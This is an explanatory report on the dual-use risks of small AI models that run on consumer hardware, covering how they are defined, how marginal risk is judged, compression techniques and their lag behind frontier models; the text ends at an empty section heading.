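# Dual-use risks of small, efficient AI models: malicious code, persuasion and synthetic media

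## What small models are and why their uses cut both ways

Small AI models are those that run on hardware an individual can buy, such as a phone, a laptop, a desktop computer or a single gaming graphics card. Like the large models behind commercial chatbots, they can write text and code, answer questions, and generate or alter images and speech, though usually less well. When a model runs on a private machine, no outside company sees what the owner does with it. This privacy is useful to a hospital with confidential records, but also to someone who writes malware, runs scams or makes fake intimate pictures of a classmate.

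A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and their count is the usual measure of its size. To set these numbers, the developer trains the model by running huge amounts of text, images or sound through it and adjusting the numbers little by little until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing than training. The machine loads the weights into memory, receives a request, and computes the answer one word or word fragment (a token) at a time.

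Memory usually determines whether a given machine can run a model. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated how large a model gaming cards can hold. The card's memory has to fit the weights, a cache that holds the conversation so far in a form the model can reuse, and about 2 gigabytes of overhead. Each parameter takes roughly half a byte after quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits each. Nvidia's top gaming card, with 32 gigabytes of memory, has room for about 40 billion parameters, and the previous card, with 24 gigabytes, has room for about 28 billion. Both figures assume a fairly short exchange of 8,000 tokens. Models that reason at length can produce 20,000 tokens in one answer, which increases the cache from under 7 gigabytes to about 15. By the same arithmetic, the newer card then has room for roughly 25 billion parameters.

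### Hosted and open-weight models

Most people use AI through hosted models, whose weights stay on the provider's servers. Users can reach these models only through a website, app or programming interface that the provider controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) uses a deliberately broad definition of openness. The developer must make the weights widely available, but may keep the training data and code private and may attach a license that forbids certain uses. Such terms are hard to enforce, and malicious users can ignore them. Users can run open-weight models on their own hardware or rent access from one of the many companies that host them. A host at least knows which model a customer is using, but nobody has to go through a host, and a developer who regrets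 a release cannot recall the copies.

### How small is small

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a small model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the policy research organization RAND, sets the cutoff below 30 billion parameters because people can increasingly run such models on cheap hardware. Epoch AI ties its cutoff to graphics cards, and raised it from 28 billion to 40 billion parameters when a new card came out.

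*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from Stanford, instead treats a model as local if it has at most 20 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for any one token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", networks that use only some of their parts for each token. Counting active parameters makes sense for a study of energy use, since they determine how much power and time a query takes, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B counts as local in the study and fits on a high-end Apple machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, which few people own.

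A model's name is not a reliable guide to its size. The American developer Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion and needs data-center hardware. Inkling 2 Mini, with 26 billion parameters, does run on a laptop. Faisal (2026), in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*, described it as fitting on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory.

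The table applies the three definitions to four open-weight models. The last of them, GLM-5.2, comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Under 30 billion in total (Puri) | At most 20 billion active (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | Fits on one gaming card (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 billion | at most 20 billion | yes | yes | yes |
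| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | at most 20 billion | no | yes | no |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | no | yes, if the machine has the memory | no |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | no | no | no |

A small model can be defined as one that runs on consumer hardware, which at present usually means fewer than about 30 to 40 billion parameters. That threshold comes from text models, and image and speech generators can be far smaller. Puri's examples include an image generator with under a billion parameters and a speech generator with under ten million.

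Much of the best-known evidence about open-weight models concerns models too large to fit on a gaming graphics card. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best hosted ones at hacking tasks. One of the two models behind that figure was GLM-5.2, which needs a powerful workstation or a server with eight professional graphics cards, according to a speaker at AI Engineer (2026), an industry conference. Raschka notes that the original Inkling, at 975 billion parameters, is in the same general size class. Results for such models show what a company, a state or a well-funded criminal group could run in private. Finding out whether a teenager with a gaming computer could get the same results requires tests on smaller models.

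Download counts can mislead in the opposite direction. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reports that models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads among repositories that state a size, against about 1 percent for models above 100 billion. But many of the smallest models do one narrow job, such as sorting text into categories, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) warns that such models can dominate download figures. The 83 percent is therefore weak evidence of how many people run a capable general-purpose model at home.

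### The same skill, two purposes

A technology is dual-use when the same capability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. With AI models, the output would often be identical in both cases.

When a browser maker publishes a security fix, the code change reveals where the flaw was. Maintainers of related software can use it to check for the same mistake, and attackers can use it to break into machines that have not yet installed the fix. A model that can work out what a fix repairs can help either group. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

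Persuasive email is an everyday example of dual use, since it serves both marketing and phishing, in which a message tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or file. In replies to readers on AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by two of the Kapoor paper's co-authors, one of them argued that even a hosted model cannot reliably refuse to write phishing emails. The text can be innocent, since the harm is in a link or attachment that the model never sees. A model that refused to write any personalized, persuasive email would be refusing many marketers. A reader objected that a hosted service can also check the account details, the full history of requests and how they compare with those of other users. The objection is a good one, and it counts against local models, because nobody has that wider view of how they are used.

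Synthetic speech also has both helpful and harmful uses. Software that imitates a particular voice can let a patient who has lost the ability to speak sound like herself again. The same software can use a recording of someone else to fake a call asking that person's parents for money.

The amount of computing a task needs does not show whether the task is harmful. Puri estimated the computing needed to run several harmful campaigns, including disinformation, targeted phishing and voice-cloning fraud, with models under 30 billion parameters. He then profiled ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation engines. Each of these jobs needed more computing than any of the campaigns. The estimate covers only computing, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough to carry out the campaigns.

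### What people gain from running a model locally

The most obvious benefit of local models is privacy, because nobody has to send data to a third party. Kapoor and colleagues consider this especially important in healthcare and finance, where data is sensitive or regulations restrict where it may go. Ordinary gaming cards are now serious candidates for such work. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested them on business workloads, including answering questions from long documents and serving many users at once.

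Small models can also lower costs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models on about a million chat and reasoning questions and found that local models could successfully answer 88.7 percent of them if the best model was picked for each question. Individual models' average scores ran from 49.6 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters to 71.4 percent for gpt-oss-120B. In the group's simulations, sending suitable questions to local models and the rest to the cloud cut energy, computing and cost by 60 to 80 percent. Local chips delivered less accuracy per watt than data-center chips running the same models, which suggests that the savings come mainly from using smaller models, not from running them on local hardware.

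A local model also works without a connection. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reported that the model had produced a flight simulator on board an aircraft. A local model stays the same until its owner changes it. AISI lists this among the benefits of open weights, because providers can alter or withdraw hosted models whenever they like. Open weights give less protection when they run on someone else's server. The hosting company Doubleword's *Inkling-NVFP4* service, launched around a model from July 2026, closed on 30 October. Anyone with a copy of the weights could keep using the model, but only with hardware that could run 975 billion parameters. Suitable hardware is much easier to get for a 26-billion-parameter model.

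Researchers often need a model's weights to study how it works inside or how its safeguards fail, and they need the old model to repeat an old experiment. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behavior on social platforms, including toxic speech that most hosted models would have suppressed. They add that some research, such as tracing a bias to its origin, also requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models commonly withhold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the broader political case that open-weight models distribute power and reduce single points of failure.

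Defenders benefit too. Security teams have long used fuzzing tools, which feed software odd inputs until it fails, and language models can help these tools reach more of a program's code. A team can run a small model for this on a network with no outside connection.

Most of these advantages are hard to separate from the corresponding dangers. The same local processing that keeps a patient's record inside the clinic also lets a scammer write a script without passing through a provider's monitoring.

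### Marginal risk: compared with what?

A small model's ability to write phishing emails does not show that it makes the world more dangerous, because people wrote them before such models existed and hosted models can write them now. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how far they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what hosted models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. "Marginal" here means additional, and Kapoor and colleagues had to correct some readers who took it to mean small.

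Their framework has six steps, and phishing illustrates them well.

1. Name the threat: who would do what, how, and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a state agency are different cases.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Phishing was common long before them.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Spam filters and checks in the operating system work on an email whoever or whatever wrote it.
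4. Look for evidence that open models add risk on top of all this.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to anything new, including with AI of their own.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for example about how fast models will improve.

Most studies fall short at step four. Julian Hazell showed in 2023 that language models can help produce targeted phishing emails at scale. In the newsletter discussion, the authors replied that this left open whether the emails get past existing defenses and whether open models are any worse than hosted ones in this respect. They agreed that AI-written phishing might well be more effective than the manual kind. Of the seven misuse studies they examined, six had an incomplete analysis. The authors said this does not make those studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show added risk.

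They analyzed two cases and reached opposite verdicts. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. They knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model, attackers already had fuzzing tools, and defenders could use the same tools to find and patch holes first. They explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense, and results like the Firefox one are a reason to redo the analysis.

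They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them. But users could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, and once someone shared an adapted model, people with no expertise could use it. Providers of hosted models can block such requests. Size matters directly here because many prominent image models run on a phone or laptop. The authors therefore saw no feasible way to stop these models from spreading, and looked instead to action against models adapted to depict specific people and against distribution of the images.

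As its authors acknowledge, the framework does not weigh added risk against the benefits of release, so it cannot determine whether a developer should release a model, and it covers only known kinds of misuse. Still, *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right standard for judging openness. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and hosted models, and a comparison made at release cannot show what later modifications will make possible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the size of the added risk as unclear.

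The choice of baseline can also hide a slow change. If each new model allows only a little more than the previous one, every release looks harmless, even if the small increases add up to a large one over several years. Comparing a new model with last year's tools as well as last month's would reveal some of this cumulative increase.

Someone who wants an AI model without a provider's safeguards can also rent a server and run a large open-weight model on it. A harm is therefore due to small models in particular only if their size made the difference: the low cost, the lack of any rental record, the ability to work offline, or the number of people who already own a suitable machine.

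## How capability is fitted into smaller models

Small models have improved because developers train them on better material, copy skills into them from larger models, and let them compute for longer before they answer. Other techniques leave a model's skills roughly unchanged but let it run in less memory or generate text faster. Most small models released in 2026 combine several of these methods. They mainly lose knowledge of rare facts and reliability on long tasks.

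### Better training data

A model's abilities depend on its training, so developers filter out repetitive and low-quality text, add more code and worked mathematics, and train small models on far more text than earlier ones received. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and how well it does particular tasks. This work raises the developer's costs but not the user's, because a well-trained model needs no more memory than a badly trained one of the same size.

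Puri compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one fixed benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year, though he notes a common suspicion that developers tune models to such tests. Better training can improve a model without a new design. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares Nanbeige 4.1 3B, a laptop-sized model from February 2026, with Meta's much older Llama 3.2 3B and finds that their architectures are nearly the same. Raschka attributes most of Nanbeige's gain over its predecessor to additional post-training.

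Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has as many parameters as the earlier Qwen3.6-27B. It did clearly better than the older model at coding, long office tasks and operating a computer, and on some tests it beat Claude Opus 4.6 Max, a hosted model from Anthropic, according to 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026). Alibaba produced most of the scores in its own tests.

### Distillation

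In distillation, a developer has a large model write answers and worked solutions, often in enormous numbers, and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. The small model then doesn't have to learn the same skills from messy web text. However, the developer has to pay to run the large model, and the small model can copy the large one's mistakes. The small model also has less room to store what the large one learned.

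Thinking Machines combined distillation with pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. Constantin reports that the lab removed two-thirds of the specialized subnetworks in Inkling 2 Mini during training, then retrained the remaining network on a trillion tokens from a larger internal model. The resulting model solved 48.2 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that this is the highest score of any open-weight model under 100 billion parameters. The score reflects the model's design and the rest of its training as well as distillation.

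The larger model can belong to a different company. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that Thinking Machines used data from other developers' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, for the final training phase of the original Inkling.

### Quantization and memory

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, a model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 gigabytes, which is more than any gaming graphics card holds. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model takes 15 gigabytes and fits on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

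Quantization makes a model smaller by rounding its weights. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software usually divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group, which spreads the 16 values over that group's range. It may also keep the parts of the network most sensitive to rounding at higher precision. Real files are therefore somewhat larger than the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight. *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, lists the memory requirements for Qwen3.8-27B as 56 gigabytes at 16 bits, 31 at 8 bits, 16 to 19 at 4 bits and 9 to 11 at 2 bits.

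The loss in quality at 4 bits is often too small to detect in a final score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of models working as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps with tools. In all ten combinations of model and task, the difference in final score was within statistical error. In the most informative comparison, the 4-bit version did worse on 33 tasks, better on 26 and equally well on 55.

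Rounding further eventually breaks the model. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish at precisions from 8 bits down to 2, and found that performance collapsed below 3 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters performed about equally well at every precision from 8 bits to 3. The collapse limits how far people can shrink a large model to fit a small machine, even though 1-bit and 2-bit files are easy to find.

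Some developers now train in low precision from the start, which avoids the loss from converting the weights later. Thinking Machines did this for most of Inkling 2 Mini and kept the last four layers at 8 bits. The model needs about 20 gigabytes.

### Memory bandwidth and mixture-of-experts designs

To generate each token, a chip has to read all the weights it uses from memory. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second, therefore limits how fast a model can generate text. Nvidia's 24-gigabyte gaming cards have a bandwidth of roughly 1,000 gigabytes per second, so a model that requires reading 15 gigabytes per token can generate at most about 67 tokens per second. At 16 bits, the same model could generate at most 17, even if it fit on the card. Actual speeds are lower because the chip also has to read the stored conversation and the software adds delays.

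A data center can answer many users each time it reads the model's weights, while someone running a single conversation at home uses each read for that conversation alone.

Mixture-of-experts designs raise the ceiling on generation speed because, for each token, a router selects only a few of a layer's many small subnetworks, called experts. Inkling 2 Mini uses 8 of 128 experts, according to TrustList's directory entry *Inkling 2 Mini*, which draws on the developer's documentation. If a 30-billion-parameter model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, the chip reads 1.5 gigabytes per token at 4 bits, and the ceiling rises from 67 tokens a second to about 667. NVIDIA offers a 4-bit version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has these proportions.

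Artificial Analysis, a testing company, gave Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B the same score, 20, on an index that combines many benchmarks (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). Qwen uses all its parameters for every token, about five times as many as Inkling uses. Inkling generated about 38 percent more tokens per task but finished in 9.0 minutes on average, compared with 38.2 for Qwen. At hosted prices, Inkling cost $0.59 per task and Qwen cost $3.53. But GPT-6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model, scored 28 at $0.15 per task. People who want the most capability for the least money would often do better with a hosted model, so those who run a model privately usually have other reasons.

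A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but it still has to store all of them. *Local Models Within Reach* (msuiche, 2026), an essay by a developer of AI agents, concludes that active parameters are what matters for local use. That is a fair description of speed but misleading about knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in how many facts mixture-of-experts models could recall, while active parameters explained only 41 percent.

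### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more computation on each question. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and every step becomes input for the next. This lets a small model solve problems that it would get wrong if it answered immediately, but the extra steps take more time, electricity and memory. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 110,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. At the maximum speed of 67 tokens a second, that would take at least 27 minutes.

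Reasoning also helps models recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot retrieve. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when they answered directly, and 11 to 12 percent when they reasoned first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that less capable models gained the most from reasoning. But reasoning cannot recover facts a model never stored, and small models have more of these. The share of facts never stored was 85 percent at 1 billion parameters and 23 percent at 27 billion.

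Inkling 2 Mini does part of its extra computing without writing anything, by running the middle 12 of its 24 layers three times for each token. This design is called looping. In the lab's tests, a version without loops needed 7.5 percent less computing to train but 140 percent more at run time to match the looped one. Looping uses no extra storage, but the chip has to read the repeated layers again on each pass. Looping also leaves less written reasoning for people to check. In a research version of the model, three passes instead of one raised the length of task it could do without written reasoning from 16 seconds to 37.

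### Search and other tools

Tools let a model look up or calculate information it would otherwise have to store in its parameters, so it needs fewer of them. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a short program, and other software runs it and adds the result to the conversation. This takes time and memory to hold the results, and the model must be able to write valid requests consistently.

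Thinking Machines relies on tools to make up for what Inkling 2 Mini does not know. The model scores about the same as others of its size on a test of factual knowledge. Extra loops did not help the research version on such tests. But with search and other tools, Inkling 2 Mini leads open-weight models of similar size on three benchmarks.

Small models often fail at tool use because of simple errors, such as a badly formatted request. In the Polish study, software that gave the 7-billion-parameter model one chance to repair a malformed step raised its success rate from 45 to 57 percent without changing the model. However, an 11-billion-parameter model in the same study gained nothing from it at 8-bit or 3-bit precision.

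Web search also makes running a model locally less private, because the search company receives the queries. A model that searches only documents on the same machine avoids this.

### Consumer hardware and the small models of 2026

A typical gaming computer has ordinary memory for the processor and separate, faster memory on the graphics card. If a model does not fit on the card, part of it has to stay in the slower memory, and the model runs much more slowly. Some laptops and small desktops, including Apple's, instead have unified memory, which the processor and graphics chip share. A laptop with 48 or 64 gigabytes of unified memory can hold models too large for any gaming card, though it usually reads them more slowly.

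The chips that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested ranged in memory bandwidth from 546 gigabytes per second, on Apple's M4 Max, to 8,000 on data-center hardware. For the 15-gigabyte model, these bandwidths limit generation to about 36 and 533 tokens a second. Both speeds are faster than most people read, but an agent that writes 100,000 tokens for one task would take more than 45 minutes on the Apple chip.

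Consumer chips are improving, but better models have contributed more to gains in accuracy per watt. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. Accuracy per unit of energy rose 18-fold. Chips contributed a factor of 5.9 to that gain because newer chips also finish sooner. Puri found that bandwidth and processing power were rising in both MacBooks and data-center chips. US export controls restrict many of the fastest data-center chips but none of the MacBook chips he examined.

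The table compares five open-weight models from 2026. The memory and speed columns give calculated values, based on an assumed 4 bits per parameter and a bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes per second.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters read per token | Memory for weights | Most tokens per second | Suitable device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.1 3B | 3 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 667 | Laptop |
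| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | 26 billion | 4 billion | 13 GB | 500 | High-end laptop |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 5.4 billion, counting loops | 13 GB | 370 | Mac with 32 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 74 | 24 GB gaming card or Mac with 24 GB |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (Alibaba) | 80 billion | 3 billion | 40 GB | 667 | Computer with over 51 GB free |

Qwen3-Coder-Next is too large to count as a small model here, but a well-equipped laptop can run it. Raschka reports that it scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model, on a hard software engineering test. The Canadian company Cohere released a much smaller model, Tiny Aya, which has 3.35 billion parameters and comes in versions for different groups of languages. Its license forbids commercial use.

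Some small models can run on older hardware. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) recommends a 24-gigabyte RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, as enough to run the model as an agent. It calls 32 gigabytes comfortable and says that 48 removes most of the compromises. However, *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* (Tom's Hardware) found severe bottlenecks in the software that runs the model, which extra memory could not overcome.

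### Rare facts

Skills compress much better than facts. Li illustrates the difference with the founding year of an institution, which a model has to store because it can't be derived by reasoning. Picking one year out of about 500 takes about nine bits, whatever the model's design. Grammar, coding and arithmetic follow rules that apply to many cases, so better training can fit them into fewer parameters.

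To test this, he put questions at seven levels of obscurity to open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models showed no detectable improvement in recalling rare facts over older ones of the same size, even though small models had improved quickly on reasoning tests over the same period. For misuse, this suggests that small models will become capable of tasks that need general writing or coding skill sooner than tasks that depend on obscure details, unless they can look those details up.

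Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, reached a similar result with academic references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

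P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three letters are constants fitted to the data. Size and topic together explained 60 percent of the variation across four model families, and 74 to 94 percent within single families. In three of the families, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the quality score by 0.22 to 0.24.

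One proposed explanation is that a network stores more facts than it has separate internal directions to keep them in, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition in training strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference. If this is right, small models lose rare facts first. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it.

Heavy quantization further reduces how much a small model knows. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. The paper cites an earlier estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter at 8-bit precision, but only about 0.7 at 4-bit. By that estimate, a 30-billion-parameter model would hold 60 billion bits of knowledge at 8-bit precision and 21 billion at 4-bit. A 15-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision takes up the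 same 15 gigabytes of memory as a 30-billion-parameter model at 4-bit, and would hold more facts, although the larger model might still reason better. The estimate comes from experiments with artificial facts, so real models may differ.

### Reliability over long tasks

Small losses in accuracy compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to about 13 percent. Real agents can often notice and fix errors, so their success also depends on how well they recover.

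Compressed models lose more performance in tests on realistic tasks than in tests of single skills. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarizes an earlier study by Dong and colleagues, who tested compressed models on twelve agent tasks. Quantizing to 4 bits reduced performance by 1 to 3 percent on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications.

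Quantization can do damage that doesn't show up in final scores. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* found no clear change in task success at 4 bits, but concludes that quantization still amplified failures along the way, which didn't affect the final score because the agents could tolerate errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied 4-bit coding agents that could run their programs and revise them. Their accuracy on competition problems could stay the same even when the ways they reached solutions, used tools and failed all changed. Every model scored zero on the hardest problems, so those problems couldn't be used to measure the effect of quantization.

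Higher precision also does not reliably help an agent recover when a tool fails. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models on matched tasks. The 8-bit version of a Llama model did between 0 and 20 points better than the 4-bit version, depending on the wording of the instructions. For a Qwen model, the 8-bit version did anywhere from 50 points worse to 35 points better. A test with a single set of instructions could therefore make the same 4-bit model look much more or much less reliable than the 8-bit version.

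## How far small models trail the strongest ones

Researchers usually measure how far a class of models trails the frontier by its capability lag, the time it takes to match a level of performance that a frontier model has reached. Estimates usually cover the best open-weight models of any size, most of which need a server. Most estimates from 2026 put their lag between 3 and 10 months. Models that fit on consumer hardware trail by more, and researchers have measured their lag much less often. The last full estimate for models that fit on one gaming graphics card, from August 2025, was 6 to 12 months, and the limited evidence since then is consistent with it.

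### The best open-weight models of any size

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day in that period, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date.

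The "not significantly better" standard is generous to open-weight models. Because ECI scores are uncertain, the researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5 percent of the samples. If they had required it to score higher outright, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

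Other methods give similar results for general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks models can complete by how long they take humans. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI reported about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported six to seven months for hacking.

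The lag measured on a single day depends heavily on when the last big release happened. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time since a hosted model first reached the score of the current best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

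The gap remains, though some people expected it to have closed by now. In mid-2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line from one index until the lag reached zero. Raschka's 93-day lag was measured on that date, on a related index. Dborin's average over 18 tests was a better guide, since it had stayed flat at just under five months. Epoch AI's figures also give no sign of a shrinking lag, since its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

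All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Leading labs don't always release their most capable models, so the lag behind the best models in existence is longer.

### Public tests and private tests

Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so they can end up in a model's training data by accident. A developer can also train a model on similar questions until its score rises. Private benchmarks make both less likely.

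A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models trailed hosted models by roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a hosted model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By this measure, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has since grown on both kinds of benchmark.

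The lag measured on private tests could be too high. OpenAI had some access to one of the private benchmarks, and hosted models had some exposure to the questions in another, which may have raised the hosted models' scores. Testers also often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. However, the analysts speculated that the lag could be even longer on everyday work, because developers of hosted models have more business customers and more feedback from real use.

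In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its widely used Intelligence Index so that 60 percent of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The lead of the best hosted model over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. That open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published. Among models that people could download, the best scored 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The company also added harder science and coding tasks, so the private tests explain only some of the increase.

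### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models for a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The researchers collected the top scores of models small enough for the card, fitted a trend line to them, fitted another to the frontier, and measured the average time between the lines. They did this for four measures:

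| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags are not independent, because the index then included the other two tests. The longest lag came from the only measure that relies on people's judgments of answers to their own questions. On that measure, small models were gaining about 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

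Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate counts only models whose weights fit entirely in the card's memory. Owners who accept slower answers or heavier compression can run larger models, which would shorten the lag a little.

Epoch AI had published no update for consumer hardware by the end of October 2026, but its ECI data can be used for a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 when it was released in April 2025. The small model was therefore at least ten months behind, by the same strict standard that put the best open-weight models six months behind. This estimate is uncertain because the Qwen score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151.

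A second check gives a shorter lag. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* summarizes a comparison that Artificial Analysis published in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release. Qwen3.5-27B scored 42, level with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, close to GPT-5 at its low setting. GPT-5 has stronger settings than these, so the small models had not caught up with the strongest models of August 2025.

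By August 2026, the best small model seemed to have almost caught up with the largest open-weight ones. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the index, one point behind GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026). It scores 20 on the index's later version, but the new tests are different and often harder, so the drop does not show that Alibaba tuned the model to the old ones. The gaps between models on the later version are more informative. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is 12 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B, and Claude Opus 5.5 is 38 points ahead. Some of the 12 points must come from improvements in GLM, but the August scores probably overstated how close the small model was.

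Qwen3.8-27B is also far from typical. When it scored 52, Artificial Analysis ranked it first among 135 open-weight models of similar size, whose median score was 9. On its current index, a model with 36 billion parameters scores 14, one with 15 billion scores 11, and Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion, scores 6. A lag calculated from the best small model therefore reflects what a well-informed user can run, but most small models are much further behind the strongest ones.

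### How fast a fixed level gets smaller and cheaper

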